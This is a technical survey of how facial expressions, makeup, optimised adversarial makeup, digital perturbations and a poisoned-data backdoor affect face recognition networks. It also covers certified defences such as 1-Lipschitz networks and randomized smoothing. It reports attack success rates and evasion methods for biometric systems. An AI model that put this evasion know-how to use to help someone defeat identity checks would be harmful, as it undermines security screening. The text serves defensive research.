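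Peña and colleagues attribute the weakness to the shortage of unusual expressions in the training data, but their own figures fit this explanation poorly. In the dataset used to train VGG16 and ResNet-50, disgust was about ten times as common as sadness and twenty times as common as fear, yet both networks were worst at recognising faces that showed disgust. This may be because disgust deforms more of the face.

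They also conclude that hiding one's identity with an expression is "easy and particularly harmful". That was a reasonable warning about VGG16. For the ArcFace-trained network, the average distance between a neutral photograph and one showing disgust was 0.65, against 0.51 for surprise. If the embeddings had length one, as is usual, these distances correspond to angles of about 38 and 30 degrees, well below the 74-degree limit that Yang and colleagues computed for ArcFace. A few people's embeddings may move much further than the average, and the researchers expected larger losses where expression combines with poor lighting or an awkward angle.

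Their other conclusion, that expressions cannot be used for impersonation, is too strong. Over the set of pairs as a whole, distances between different people barely changed with expression, but an impersonator needs only one person whose reference happens to be close.

The second study, *The Effects of Facial Expressions on Face Biometric System's Reliability* (Alrubaish and Zagrouba, 2020), compared distances between landmarks on the faces of 36 people, much as a geometric matcher would, and did not run a recognition network. Biometric Update's *It's disgusting what can fool facial recognition* reported the result as evidence that disgust can "fool biometric systems". A disgusted face was 92% similar to a neutral one, while a sad face was 94% similar. This is weak evidence, because a happy face scored about the same as a disgusted one, and smiling is not thought to defeat border gates.

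### Disguises and bold makeup

Ordinary accessories are a smaller problem for recent networks than for older ones. In Kang and colleagues' tests, using software to add a fringe and glasses to photographs lowered FaceNet's score by 4.4 points and AdaFace's by 0.5. This finding does not extend to glasses and patches printed with a computed pattern, for which a certificate has to cover any change within part of the face.

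Kang and colleagues applied five makeup styles, including a flashy one and one with smoky eyes. None of the 19 networks lost more than 1.6 points, and the commercial services lost between 0.5 and 1.4. These results do not support the popular claim that a bold enough design will defeat current systems. *Investigation into the reliability of facial recognition systems*, a 2020 study, also reports low error with makeup alone. The equal error rate, which is the rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, was below 1% with either full makeup or changes of expression alone, but rose to 4.68% when the two were combined. Testing each change separately can therefore miss a noticeable rise in errors when they occur together.

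In the most informative test, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) put ten men and ten women on a watchlist and filmed them walking past two cameras in a corridor (*Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*). The recognition network was an ArcFace model of the same type that had performed so well on faces showing disgust. Each person walked the corridor without makeup, with a randomly chosen natural-looking makeup design, and with a design optimised to prevent recognition. A makeup artist applied both designs.

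Without makeup, the system recognised people in 47.57% of the frames in which it found their faces. This figure is low because the cameras filmed moving people at different angles and in different light, and because the threshold was fairly strict, requiring embeddings to lie within about 55 degrees of each other.

Random makeup reduced recognition to 33.73% of frames, but the effect varied widely between people. One woman's rate fell from 34.74% to 4.39%, a man's stayed near 66.2%, and another woman's rose from 49.52% to 54.46%. Each person walked only once in each condition, so some of this variation may come from how they held their heads. A surveillance system also does not need to recognise a person in every frame, and this one raised an alert after seven recognised frames.

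The popular claim is therefore wrong for ordinary cosmetics, even fairly heavy ones. Makeup can reduce recognition, especially of people who are moving, but someone who puts on more of it has no good reason to expect to avoid recognition. These tests do not cover the painted geometric shapes that often illustrate the claim. Guetta and colleagues excluded drawn shapes because they wanted makeup that a guard would not notice.

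### Changes computed against a network

The optimised designs reduced recognition in the corridor to 1.22% of frames. Guetta and colleagues had developed them on a substitute network, FaceNet, without querying the ArcFace model.

The optimised makeup changed the colour of the photographs slightly less than the random makeup did, averaging 2.64 on a measure of added colour, compared with 2.85. The difference in recognition must therefore come from the design and not the amount of makeup. The same distinction separated a smile from the worst-case change in the eigenface example, but this test used living people and a modern network.

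The study tested designs made for particular people, all aged between 20 and 28, against one network. It does not show that a single design would work for everyone, or that the same designs would defeat a network trained several years later. Other researchers have optimised changes other than cosmetics by searching a face generator for combinations of smile, pose and glasses that cause a missed match.

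Defences have mostly been tested against changes to the digital image. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition held with the International Joint Conference on Biometrics. The organisers gave the teams examples of ten attacks, then tested their systems on four, three of them new to the teams. The organisers prepared 44,000 dodging attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks without using the teams' networks.

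In one part of the competition, the teams had to detect altered images. The winning detector missed 0.19% of them and wrongly flagged 3.47% of clean ones. Images with a grid of black lines drawn over the face were the hardest to detect. Given one clean image and one with the grid, another team's detector would rate the one with the grid as more suspicious only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

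In the other part, teams had to keep recognising faces despite the attacks. The winner applied a simple blur to each image before running FaceNet on it. This worked well against one of the computed attacks, which succeeded in 14.00% of dodging attempts and 6.10% of impersonation attempts. Another computed attack, confined to small patches, succeeded in 40.63% of dodging attempts and 19.84% of impersonation attempts.

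The two cruder attacks succeeded far more often. The black grid caused missed matches in 71.09% of attempts, and changing the most significant bits of the pixel values caused them in 81.75%. Neither attack involves any calculation about the network. Blurring can remove a faint computed pattern, but it can't restore the parts of a face covered by black lines. The winning defence therefore worked best against the most sophisticated kind of attack and worst against these simple ones.

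One entry used adversarial training and came last, with attacks succeeding 52.50% of the time. It recognised faces poorly even in unaltered images, where its equal error rate was 39.24%, so its failure is weak evidence against adversarial training itself. However, Kang and colleagues tested two adversarially trained versions of a better network and found that accuracy on clean photographs fell from 99.53% to about 91%.

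Tremoço and colleagues conclude that dodging was consistently easier than impersonation. In the comparisons that used the same attack for both, this holds for three of the four entries. The exception is the adversarially trained entry, which resisted dodging slightly better than impersonation.

None of the competition's attacks used a grimace, a disguise or makeup. *RobFR*, the earlier benchmark, also measures resistance to digital attacks. Such tests are relevant where someone can alter an image after it is taken, for example by uploading an edited photograph. At a staffed gate with a secure camera, attackers can change only their own appearance, so the competition's success rates don't apply.

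### A network trained to react to a smile

An attacker who can interfere with training can fool a network with an ordinary expression. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) planted a backdoor, a hidden response that only a particular trigger activates. They added mislabelled photographs to the training data so that a network would identify anyone with the chosen expression as one particular person.

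The network classified celebrity photographs into ten known identities. With the larger of two amounts of mislabelled training photographs, a natural smile produced the false identity in 90% of tests, a slightly open mouth in 80%, arched eyebrows in 70% and narrowed eyes in 60%. Each figure comes from only ten photographs, so the true rate for the smile could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The network with the smile trigger still identified 94% of ordinary photographs correctly, so a buyer who checked only its accuracy might have noticed nothing wrong.

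Existing defences had mixed results. NNoculation, a method for repairing suspect networks, cut the success rate of arched eyebrows and narrowed eyes to 20% or less, but the smile still succeeded 70% to 90% of the time. In several other tests, the poisoned photographs were hard to tell from normal ones because an expression spreads across the face and looks different on each person.

Sarkar and colleagues tested a small classifier with ten identities, which did not compare embeddings and was far simpler than a border gate system. Their experiment still shows that insensitivity to expression depends on the training data, since a modest number of bad labels made the network's answer depend on a smile it had previously ignored. A certificate calculated on the finished network would still be valid for its stated set of changes, because the proof uses the network as trained, even if the training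 data was poisoned.

### The change nobody has tried

Testers can estimate how often a kind of change defeats recognition if they sample at random from the changes that matter. Before their corridor test, Guetta and colleagues applied random digital makeup to still photographs of 20 participants, and the ArcFace model identified all 20 correctly. At one-sided 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. A larger trial with no failures would lower that limit.

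The limit applies only to makeup chosen in the same random way. With optimised digital makeup, the same network failed to identify any of the same 20 people. Testing 20,000 random designs instead of 20 would have made the first estimate more precise, but might not have included any of the designs that fooled the network. An attacker can search for those designs and also change the expression, the glasses or the angle of the head at the same time. It is unknown whether an untried combination would succeed.

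## Guarantees from networks with bounded sensitivity

Limiting how strongly a network reacts to its input also protects against untested combinations of changes, provided the total change to the image is small. Without such a limit, small changes can fool ordinary recognition networks. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), attackers with full access to a network made it err on 26.4% of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, using changes with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.25. With a norm of up to 0.75, they succeeted on 99.8%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting every colour value in a face crop by a single step gives a norm of about 0.75. On FairFace, a collection of mostly non-Caucasian faces, changes with a norm of at most 0.25 were enough for 89.9% of photographs.

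A 1-Lipschitz network rules out such violent reactions. The eigenface projection is 1-Lipschitz automatically, but a deep network has to be designed for it.

### Why not measure an existing network?

Any network made of standard convolutions and activations has a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. An engineer who knew this constant could certify a network already in use by dividing its decision margin by the constant.

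The easy way to bound a network's constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. For a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the constant is the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any input. But the product can be far higher than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal changes and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave every change as it was, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. Ten such pairs in a row give a bound of about a million, even though the true constant is still 1.

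Most networks really are sensitive, so a better estimate of their sensitivity would not give them strong guarantees. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same small photograph. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, had a score gap of 10.2 in favour of the correct category, yet a change with a norm of about 0.07 closed it. The 1-Lipschitz classifier had a certified radius of about 0.24 on that photograph. A wide score gap is therefore evidence of robustness only if the network's sensitivity is known.

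Zhang and Sun propose a test suite for evaluating trained face recognition systems, including those supplied by a third party, as a less demanding alternative to running attacks or measuring the Lipschitz constant. A test suite makes sense for a buyer who cannot redesign the network, but passing it proves nothing about images outside the suite. Getting a guarantee with practical effort requires building a limit on sensitivity into the network before training.

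### Building the limit into each layer

If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole network. Each layer could meet this condition by shrinking its input a little, but the shrinkage accumulates. If 22 layers each shortened a vector by 10%, its length would fall from 2 to about 0.2. Most designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length.

Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the error, which soon makes a weight matrix non-orthogonal. Brau and colleagues sort the remedies by where they act. One remedy adds a penalty to the training objective, based on the size of WᵀW − I, where W is the weight matrix and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal. But training minimizes the penalty together with the classification error, so W usually ends up only close to orthogonal, which is not enough for a proof.

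A stricter remedy is to train a different set of numbers and compute the weights from them. One formula takes any square matrix θ and produces

W = exp(θ − θᵀ)

which is always orthogonal. In the two-by-two case, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number a, and the formula gives a rotation by a radians. Training can set a to any value without breaking the guarantee.

The third remedy changes the optimizer so that it removes the part of each training step that would make the weight matrix non-orthogonal, then moves the matrix along the curved surface formed by all orthogonal matrices. No one has found a way to do this directly for convolutions, the layers that most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels.

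The other components matter too. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It never magnifies a change, but it can shorten a vector. For example, (3, −4), which has length 5, becomes (3, 0), which has length 3. An alternative, GroupSort, puts small groups of numbers in descending order, which leaves the length unchanged. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can double a change unless the layer has a special form. The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

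These restrictions might prevent a network from learning the function it needs. Mathematicians have shown that some 1-Lipschitz designs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function whose output is a single number. Whether this extends to outputs with many numbers, such as a face embedding, is not known.

### From distance to angle

For a face matcher, the limit on how far the embedding can move must be converted into a limit on how much its direction can change, which takes simple trigonometry.

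Let n be the length of the probe's raw embedding, before the system rescales it to length one. If an attacker changes the probe by an ℓ2 norm of ε, the raw embedding stays within a ball of radius ε around its old position. As long as ε is smaller than n, the ball does not contain the origin. Seen from the origin, the most extreme direction in the ball runs along a line that just touches its surface. That line, the radius to the point of contact and the old embedding form a right-angled triangle, with n as the hypotenuse and ε opposite the angle at the origin. So

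largest possible turn = arcsin(ε / n)

Now let θ be the angle between probe and reference, and let τ be the threshold angle, below which the system accepts. Turning the probe's embedding by some amount changes θ by at most that amount. A match survives if the largest possible turn is smaller than τ − θ, and a non-match survives if it is smaller than θ − τ. Solving for ε gives

certified radius for a match = n · sin(τ − θ)

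certified radius for a non-match = n · sin(θ − τ)

These formulas apply when the difference between the angles is below 90 degrees. If it is larger, the radius is simply n.

If a genuine pair is 40 degrees apart and the threshold is 70 degrees, the margin is 30 degrees, whose sine is 0.5. The certified radius is then 1 if the raw embedding has length 2, and 0.1 if it has length 0.2, although the similarity score and the decision are the same in both cases. The first radius is about seven times the usual benchmark of 36/255, or about 0.14, while the second falls short of it. Even the larger radius is only about a tenth of the 9.5 estimated earlier for a smile.

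Paik and colleagues describe their theorem as the first certified robustness result for open-set face recognition. Their finding that the radius is proportional to the length of the raw embedding matches the derivation above. They also derive an upper limit on the radius that a system can achieve.

Suppose the system accepts one photograph for a given reference and rejects another, and the two photographs are 10 apart in the ℓ2 norm. Their certified radii cannot add up to more than 10, however the network is designed. If they did, the certified balls around the two photographs would overlap, and the system would have to both accept and reject every image in the overlap.

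The formulas assume that the attacker cannot alter the reference. If the attacker can also tamper with the photograph at enrolment, both embeddings can turn, and the two angles add up. In the example with length 2, suppose both raw embeddings have that length and the attacker can change each image by the same amount. Each embedding may then turn by only 15 degrees, and the certificate shrinks from 1 to about 0.52 per image.

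A search needs a slightly different calculation. To guarantee that a stranger stays unmatched, the operator has to use the angle to the closest entry in the gallery. To guarantee which of two enrolled people comes first, the operator can use half the difference between their angles:

certified radius for the order = n · sin((θ₂ − θ₁) / 2)

If the right person is at 40 degrees and the runner-up at 80, this gives 0.34n. The figure is conservative because it assumes that a single movement can be the worst possible for both angles at once.

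### Why ordinary training leaves tiny certificates

Paik and colleagues found that their theorem was of little practical use with typical training, which produced very small certified radii. The formula suggests that this is because ArcFace and similar methods score a photograph by the cosine of an angle, which does not depend on the embedding's length. A network that shortened all its embeddings to a tenth of their length would get the same training score, but every certified radius would be ten times smaller.

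Embeddings can also be expected to be short because the network has to give nearly the same direction to photographs of one person, which can differ greatly in lighting and background. It does this partly by discarding information, and a 1-Lipschitz network cannot amplify what remains to restore the lost length.

Multiplying the finished embeddings by ten does not help, since this also multiplies the Lipschitz constant by ten. Adding a fixed vector to every embedding lengthens them and leaves the network 1-Lipschitz, but it can shrink the certified radius because it pulls all faces towards one direction. Suppose two strangers' embeddings have length 1 and lie 90 degrees apart, with the threshold at 70 degrees. The certified radius is 0.34. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to both lengthens the embeddings to about 10.05, but it reduces the angle between them to 8.1 degrees and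 the angle that corresponds to the old threshold to 6.5 degrees. The certified radius falls to 0.27.

Training therefore has to favour large certificates. Paik and colleagues proposed an alternative training method that does this and supported it with experiments on a proof-of-concept system.

Losses for certified classifiers can reward a wide margin. One common loss, the hinge loss, measures how far a photograph's score gap falls short of the required gap. If the required gap is 0.20, a gap of 0.15 gives a loss of 0.05, and a gap of 0.25 gives a loss of zero. If a face network used raw scores, n · cos θ, in such a loss, longer embeddings would widen the gap, so training could reduce the loss by lengthening them. In the earlier ArcFace example, a woman's photograph lay 40 degrees from her own centre and 60 from the nearest other one. The raw gap would be 0.05 with an embedding of length 0.2,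 and 0.53 with one of length 2.

### A certified face matcher in use

Paik and colleagues released a 22-layer convolutional network trained on MS1MV3, a large public collection of face photographs. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, a later paper from the same laboratory, reports its accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The network accepted 83.97% of genuine pairs at a threshold that let through 0.1% of impostor pairs. At the threshold with the best overall accuracy, it accepted 94.80% of genuine pairs and 3.2% of impostor pairs.

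The second result means that the certified model decided about 95.8% of pairs correctly. AdaFace, an uncertified network, got 99.83% in Kang and colleagues' tests on the same collection, so the certified model makes roughly 25 times as many errors, which a border agency would find hard to accept. The figure at the strict threshold is less precise than it looks, because 0.1% of the collection's 3,000 impostor pairs is only three pairs.

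The strict threshold is a cosine of 0.231, or about 77 degrees. At this threshold, a genuine pair at 40 degrees has a certified radius of 0.60n, where n is the embedding length, so a length of roughly 0.24 is enough to reach the benchmark of 0.14. Two unrelated embeddings typically lie near 90 degrees, where the radius is only 0.231n, and the required length rises to roughly 0.61. The certificate is therefore stronger against dodging than against impersonation, the opposite of the result in most attack experiments. The proof allows for an embedding that moves directly toward another person's reference, but an attacker may be unable to move a real network's embedding in that direction.

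The later paper also attacked this model and four adversarially trained ones. In the first attack, software repeatedly queried a system and adjusted one person's photograph until the system accepted it as another person. In the second, a generator produced a new face of a chosen sex or race that the system would accept as a target of a different sex or race. All results in the table use thresholds that accept 0.1% of impostor pairs.

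| Network | Genuine pairs accepted | Adjusted photographs succeeded | Generated faces succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified model | 83.97% | 25.53% | 76–91% |
| TRADES training, CosFace loss | 51.90% | 3.73% | 0% |
| PGD training, ArcFace loss | 38.88% | 2.27% | 0% |
| PGD training, CosFace loss | 28.47% | 1.60% | 0% |
| TRADES training, ArcFace loss | 12.84% | 1.67% | 0% |

The comparison that makes the certified model look easiest to fool is uneven. The other networks rejected roughly half or more of the genuine pairs, and such strictness also makes impersonation harder. They were also trained on a different dataset, CASIA-WebFace. When the testers relaxed each threshold to the one with the best accuracy, generated faces made without querying the target fooled one of the adversarially trained networks more often than they fooled the certified model.

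Neither attack contradicts the certificate. The photograph adjustments that fooled the certified model had an average ℓ2 norm of 6.71, well beyond the sizes such proofs usually cover. A generated face does not start from anyone's photograph, so there is no original decision for a certificate to cover. For an operator, though, accepting an impostor is a failure even when the certificate holds, and a small certified radius does not stop an impostor who can submit a completely new image.

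### Other ways to measure a change

The choice of norm matters because an ℓ2 certificate gives only a weak guarantee in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. In a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels, changing every value by the same small amount gives an ℓ2 norm 194 times as large as the ℓ∞ norm. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.005, little more than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

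A network can instead limit its sensitivity to ℓ∞ changes directly. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaces the usual weighted sum in each neuron with an ℓ∞ distance. No output of such a network can change by more than the largest change to any input value. For a classifier, the certified radius is then half the gap between the two highest scores.

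Carrying this over to faces has a cost, because the matcher still compares angles. If each number in a 512-number embedding can move by ε, the whole embedding can move by √512 · ε, or about 22.6ε. The angular argument then gives

certified ℓ∞ radius for a match = n · sin(τ − θ) / 22.6

For embeddings of equal length, that is almost nine times better than converting an ℓ2 certificate. This comparison does not establish whether a network of this kind could produce embeddings as long and still tell people apart.

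### Certified similarity and larger classifiers

The task closest to certified face matching is measuring how alike two images look to people. *LipSim* (2023) does this with a 1-Lipschitz network and also compares embeddings by their cosine. It first trains the network on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, to reproduce the embeddings of DreamSim, an uncertified measure of perceived similarity. It then refines the network on human judgements about which of two images looks more like a third. *LipSim* reports good ordinary accuracy and state-of-the-art certified accuracy on those judgements.

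The same method might work for faces, with an accurate recognition network as the teacher. But a 1-Lipschitz student could not copy such a teacher exactly, because it has to place nearly identical photographs close together even where the teacher places them far apart. The teacher's sensitivity to small changes makes it easy to attack, but the student would lose accuracy wherever the teacher relies on faint detail to separate two people.

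Bounding a classifier's sensitivity lowers its accuracy, though the loss is shrinking. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) reports certified accuracy of 70.1% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten categories, and 35.0% on ImageNet, both at a radius of 36/255. Certified networks tend to underfit, meaning that they do not learn even their training data well. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) attributes this to certified training needing more capacity and data than standard training, while its constraints make extra capacity hard to use. More data helps, but Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added only about 5% to certified accuracy.

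*LipNeXt* (ICLR 2026) addresses the capacity problem by scaling 1-Lipschitz classifiers to billions of parameters. Its optimizer keeps the matrices orthogonal, so it cannot use convolutions. Each layer rotates the numbers stored at every position in the image, shifts some of them to neighbouring positions, and rotates them back. None of these steps changes the length of the data vector. *LipNeXt* reports the best ordinary and certified accuracy to date on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. No version trained on faces appears to have been published, so it is unknown how much of the certified face matcher's accuracy gap a larger network would close.

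It is also harder to be sure that a certificate is sound when the network is larger. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A common method for finding a layer's constant also approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the layer look less sensitive than it is. If every estimate in a 22-layer network were 2% too low and the software used those estimates to rescale the weights, the network could magnify a change by a factor of about 1.56 while its certificates assumed a factor of 1. A radius stated as 1 should then be 0.64.

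Errors like these have already undermined a published certifier. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of the reference software for GloRo, a well-known method for training certified classifiers. The check uncovered flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although the testers found adversarial examples within that distance. Methods that approach a layer's constant from above avoid underestimating it. *LipNeXt* saves time by training at reduced numerical precision, so the rounding throughout its pipeline needs checking as well.

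## Guarantees from averaging over random noise

A 1-Lipschitz face matcher needs a specially designed network, and the one that Paik and colleagues trained makes far more errors than an ordinary network. Randomized smoothing can use an ordinary network. The system adds different random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out how much the image can change without changing that answer.

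Their theorem assumes nothing about the network. The certificate depends only on how often the network gives each answer on the noisy copies, which is why *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) says the method can be applied to any classifier without modification.

### From noisy copies to a radius

The operator first picks a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the random numbers that the software adds to the colour values. If these values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, a typical value moves by about a quarter of the range, and the picture looks very grainy.

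To certify a classifier's answer, Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common category. They then classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many receive that category. From the count they compute pA, a cautious lower limit on the true probability that a noisy copy gets the winning category. The other categories together can have a probability of at most 1 − pA, so Cohen and colleagues use this value as pB, an upper limit for the runner-up. If pA is above one half, the software returns the category and a radius, and otherwise it abstains.

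certified radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It converts 0.5 to 0, 0.99 to 2.33 and 0.01 to −2.33. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58, which is about four times the usual benchmark of 0.14.

The formula works because a change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the network gives the same answers wherever they overlap. The shift does the most damage when the network's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to it. In that case, the winner's position on the bell curve falls by one standard deviation for each σ of shift. In the example, it starts at 2.33 and reaches 0, where the winner has only half the votes, after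 a shift of 2.33 × 0.25 = 0.58. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius follows from the vote shares alone.

In a face crop with 37,632 colour values, noise at σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 norm of about 48, which is far larger than 0.58 and five times the 9.5 estimated earlier for a smile. But the noise is spread over 37,632 directions, with a standard deviation of only 0.25 in each. A smile moves the image 9.5 in a single direction, or 38 standard deviations.

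Using more copies increases the radius only slightly. Even if all 100,000 receive the same category, pA is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. A million copies would raise this limit to about 4.3σ. To certify a change of 9.5 with 100,000 copies, the operator would need σ of at least 2.5. This means random changes two and a half times the range from black to white, which would leave no face recognizable.

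### What the confidence level means

Cohen and colleagues set the failure probability at 0.1%. This is the chance that an unusually favorable sample of noise makes the software overstate the radius. If the radius is correct, no attack within it can change the true majority answer. A border agency that certified a million checks at this level should expect at most about 1,000 overstated radii, and an overstated radius does not by itself mean a wrong decision.

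The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, which takes the majority vote over all possible noise, and not to the network inside it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certificates and security, draws the same distinction. An operator who certified the smoothed model but then saved time by running the network once on each probe without added noise would have no guarantee, because a tiny change could still fool that single run.

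### Averaging embeddings

Face recognition has no fixed list of categories for the noisy copies to vote on. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) addressed the same problem in few-shot learning, where a system must recognise categories absent from its training data after seeing only a few examples of each. The system averages the embeddings of each category's examples into a reference and assigns a new image to the category with the nearest reference, much as a face system searches a gallery.

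Their method averages the embeddings of the noisy copies. If the network gives every embedding length one, the average cannot move quickly, however erratic the network is:

movement of the averaged embedding ≤ 0.80 · (change to the image) / σ

The limit does not depend on the embedding's dimension. If the embeddings of the noisy copies point in different directions, they partly cancel and their average has a length below one, which leaves it closer to the boundary between two references. An embedding that varies more under noise therefore tends to get a smaller certificate.

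The boundary lies halfway between the two nearest references, as it did for the eigenface matcher, and the same formula gives the distance to it. Dividing that distance by the rate of movement gives

certified radius = 1.25 · σ · (distance to the boundary)

Suppose the two nearest references are at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the averaged embedding is at (0.6, 0.2). The squared distances are 0.20 and 1.00. Dividing their difference, 0.80, by twice the distance between the references gives 0.28. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is about 0.089.

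The distance formula in Pautov and colleagues' paper squares the distance between the references in the denominator, which appears to be a mistake. In the example, it would give 0.20 instead of 0.28, so the certificate would only be too conservative. If the references were only 0.5 apart, it would double the radius, and the certificate could be false.

The software estimates the average from a limited number of copies, and the noise remaining in that estimate inflates the squared distance to every reference. Pautov and colleagues remove this bias by computing two averages from separate sets of copies. They subtract the reference from each and take the dot product of the two differences, whose expected value is the true squared distance. The software keeps adding copies until it can tell which reference is nearest, and abstains if it reaches 500,000 copies first. It abstained on 1.2% to 3.8%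 of test images. Those images showed birds and everyday objects, and the network was small, so the results are weak evidence of how accurately the method would tell faces apart.

### Certificates for voices

The nearest parallel in identity checking comes from speech. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, certified networks that turn a recording into an embedding and look for the nearest enrolled speaker. They use a slightly sharper formula than Pautov and colleagues:

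certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + half the distance to the boundary)

In the example above, this gives 0.091 instead of 0.089. The advantage grows with the distance, but the size of these certificates is limited. Suppose two references are at right angles and the averaged embedding equals the correct one. The distance to the boundary is then 0.71 and the radius is only 1.05σ, while a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies would certify 3.8σ. Korzh and colleagues also found that voting among a fixed set of speakers gave larger radii than averaging.

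They tested two networks on VoxCeleb, a standard collection of celebrity speech. By default, they enrolled 1,118 speakers with five recordings each, then tested three-second recordings of 118 speakers, using σ = 0.01 and up to 100,000 noisy copies. The equal error rates in the table show how much averaging over noise reduced accuracy.

| | ECAPA-TDNN | Pyannote |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the embedding | 192 | 512 |
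| Speakers correctly identified, original network | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Equal error rate, original network | 0.34% | 1.17% |
| Equal error rate, averaged embedding | 0.89% | 1.40% |
| Computing time | about 120 seconds | about 30 seconds |

Korzh and colleagues plot certified accuracy over a range of radii. Their method did marginally better than Pautov and colleagues' older method throughout that range. The comparison may overstate the advantage, because they quote the older method's formula with the squared denominator, which understates that method's radius for references more than 60 degrees apart. Certified accuracy fell as they enrolled more speakers and rose with longer recordings.

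The certified changes are tiny. At σ = 0.01, the limit of 1.05σ for references at right angles is about 0.01. Spread evenly over the 48,000 values in a three-second recording, a change of that size moves each value by less than 0.00005, or about one and a half steps of 16-bit audio if the values run from −1 to 1. In attack experiments, both the original and the averaged Pyannote model withstood much larger changes than the certificates covered, although a stronger attack might have succeeded with smaller changes.

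The default settings also give the certificates little statistical support. The software estimates a distance to every enrolled speaker, and each estimate has a 0.1% chance of failure. By Korzh and colleagues' formula, the chance that at least one of the 1,119 estimates fails could be as high as 67%. An operator could reduce this chance to 0.1% by setting a much lower failure rate for each estimate, which would take roughly twice as many noisy copies. A face gallery with millions of entries would need the same correction, but the number of copies would grow only slowly with the gallery's size.

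Korzh and colleagues suggest that their method could also certify face biometrics. They stress that a certificate for one recording does not cover other recordings of the same speaker.

### From the nearest person to a match

A probe image of someone who is not enrolled still has a nearest reference, so a certificate that the nearest person will not change can guarantee that the system keeps returning the same wrong name. The certificate also does not show that the match would pass a threshold. Korzh and colleagues say that their method cannot certify verification, because it needs two references to compare and verification has only one.

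The averaged embedding can still certify a threshold decision if the matcher compares it with the reference by angle. The trigonometry used for 1-Lipschitz face networks applies, with the averaged embedding in place of the raw one:

certified radius for a match = 1.25 · σ · n · sin(τ − θ)

As before, n is the length of the embedding, θ is its angle to the reference, and τ is the threshold angle. With σ = 0.25, n = 0.8 and a margin of 30 degrees, the radius is 0.125, slightly below the benchmark. Sampling error would reduce it further.

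Voting is simpler and can certify more. Once the reference and threshold are fixed, verification is a classifier with two categories, accept and reject. Each noisy copy of the probe votes for one of them, and the formula becomes

certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

If at least 99% of the copies match at σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.58 again. Rescaling embeddings to length one no longer matters, because the theorem treats everything up to the final decision as a single function. An open-set search works the same way if each copy counts as a vote for an enrolled name or for "nobody". In both cases, the operator should set the threshold on noisy images, because noise changes the similarity scores.

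In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) certify this kind of threshold decision for perceptual hashes, which are compact codes that websites use to recognise re-uploaded pictures. They add noise to both the query and the stored reference, count the matches, and certify the query against changes with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.3. The certificate held for all eight hashing networks they tested, without retraining.

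The system also adjusts each reference picture imperceptibly before publication so that later copies match it more reliably. With both measures, attacks by someone who knew the whole system succeeded 11.8% of the time on average, compared with 98.6% without either. A face system could adjust its enrolled photographs too, but the benefit might be much smaller because a probe is a new photograph, sometimes taken years later, whereas a re-uploaded picture is an edited copy of the reference.

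### Lost detail, computing time and abstentions

A larger σ allows larger certificates but hides more of the detail that distinguishes categories. Cohen and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, training a new network for each noise level.

| Noise level σ | Correct without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 19% at radius 2.0 |
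| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

These results compare well with the 1-Lipschitz classifier that certified 35.0% of ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, although smoothing's guarantee has a small failure rate, unlike the 1-Lipschitz proof. Noise may reduce accuracy more for faces than for everyday objects, since two people differ less than a dog and a lorry. Gaussian noise lowered AdaFace's accuracy by about 12 percentage points in Kang and colleagues' tests, and with smoothing the network would make every decision from noisy images.

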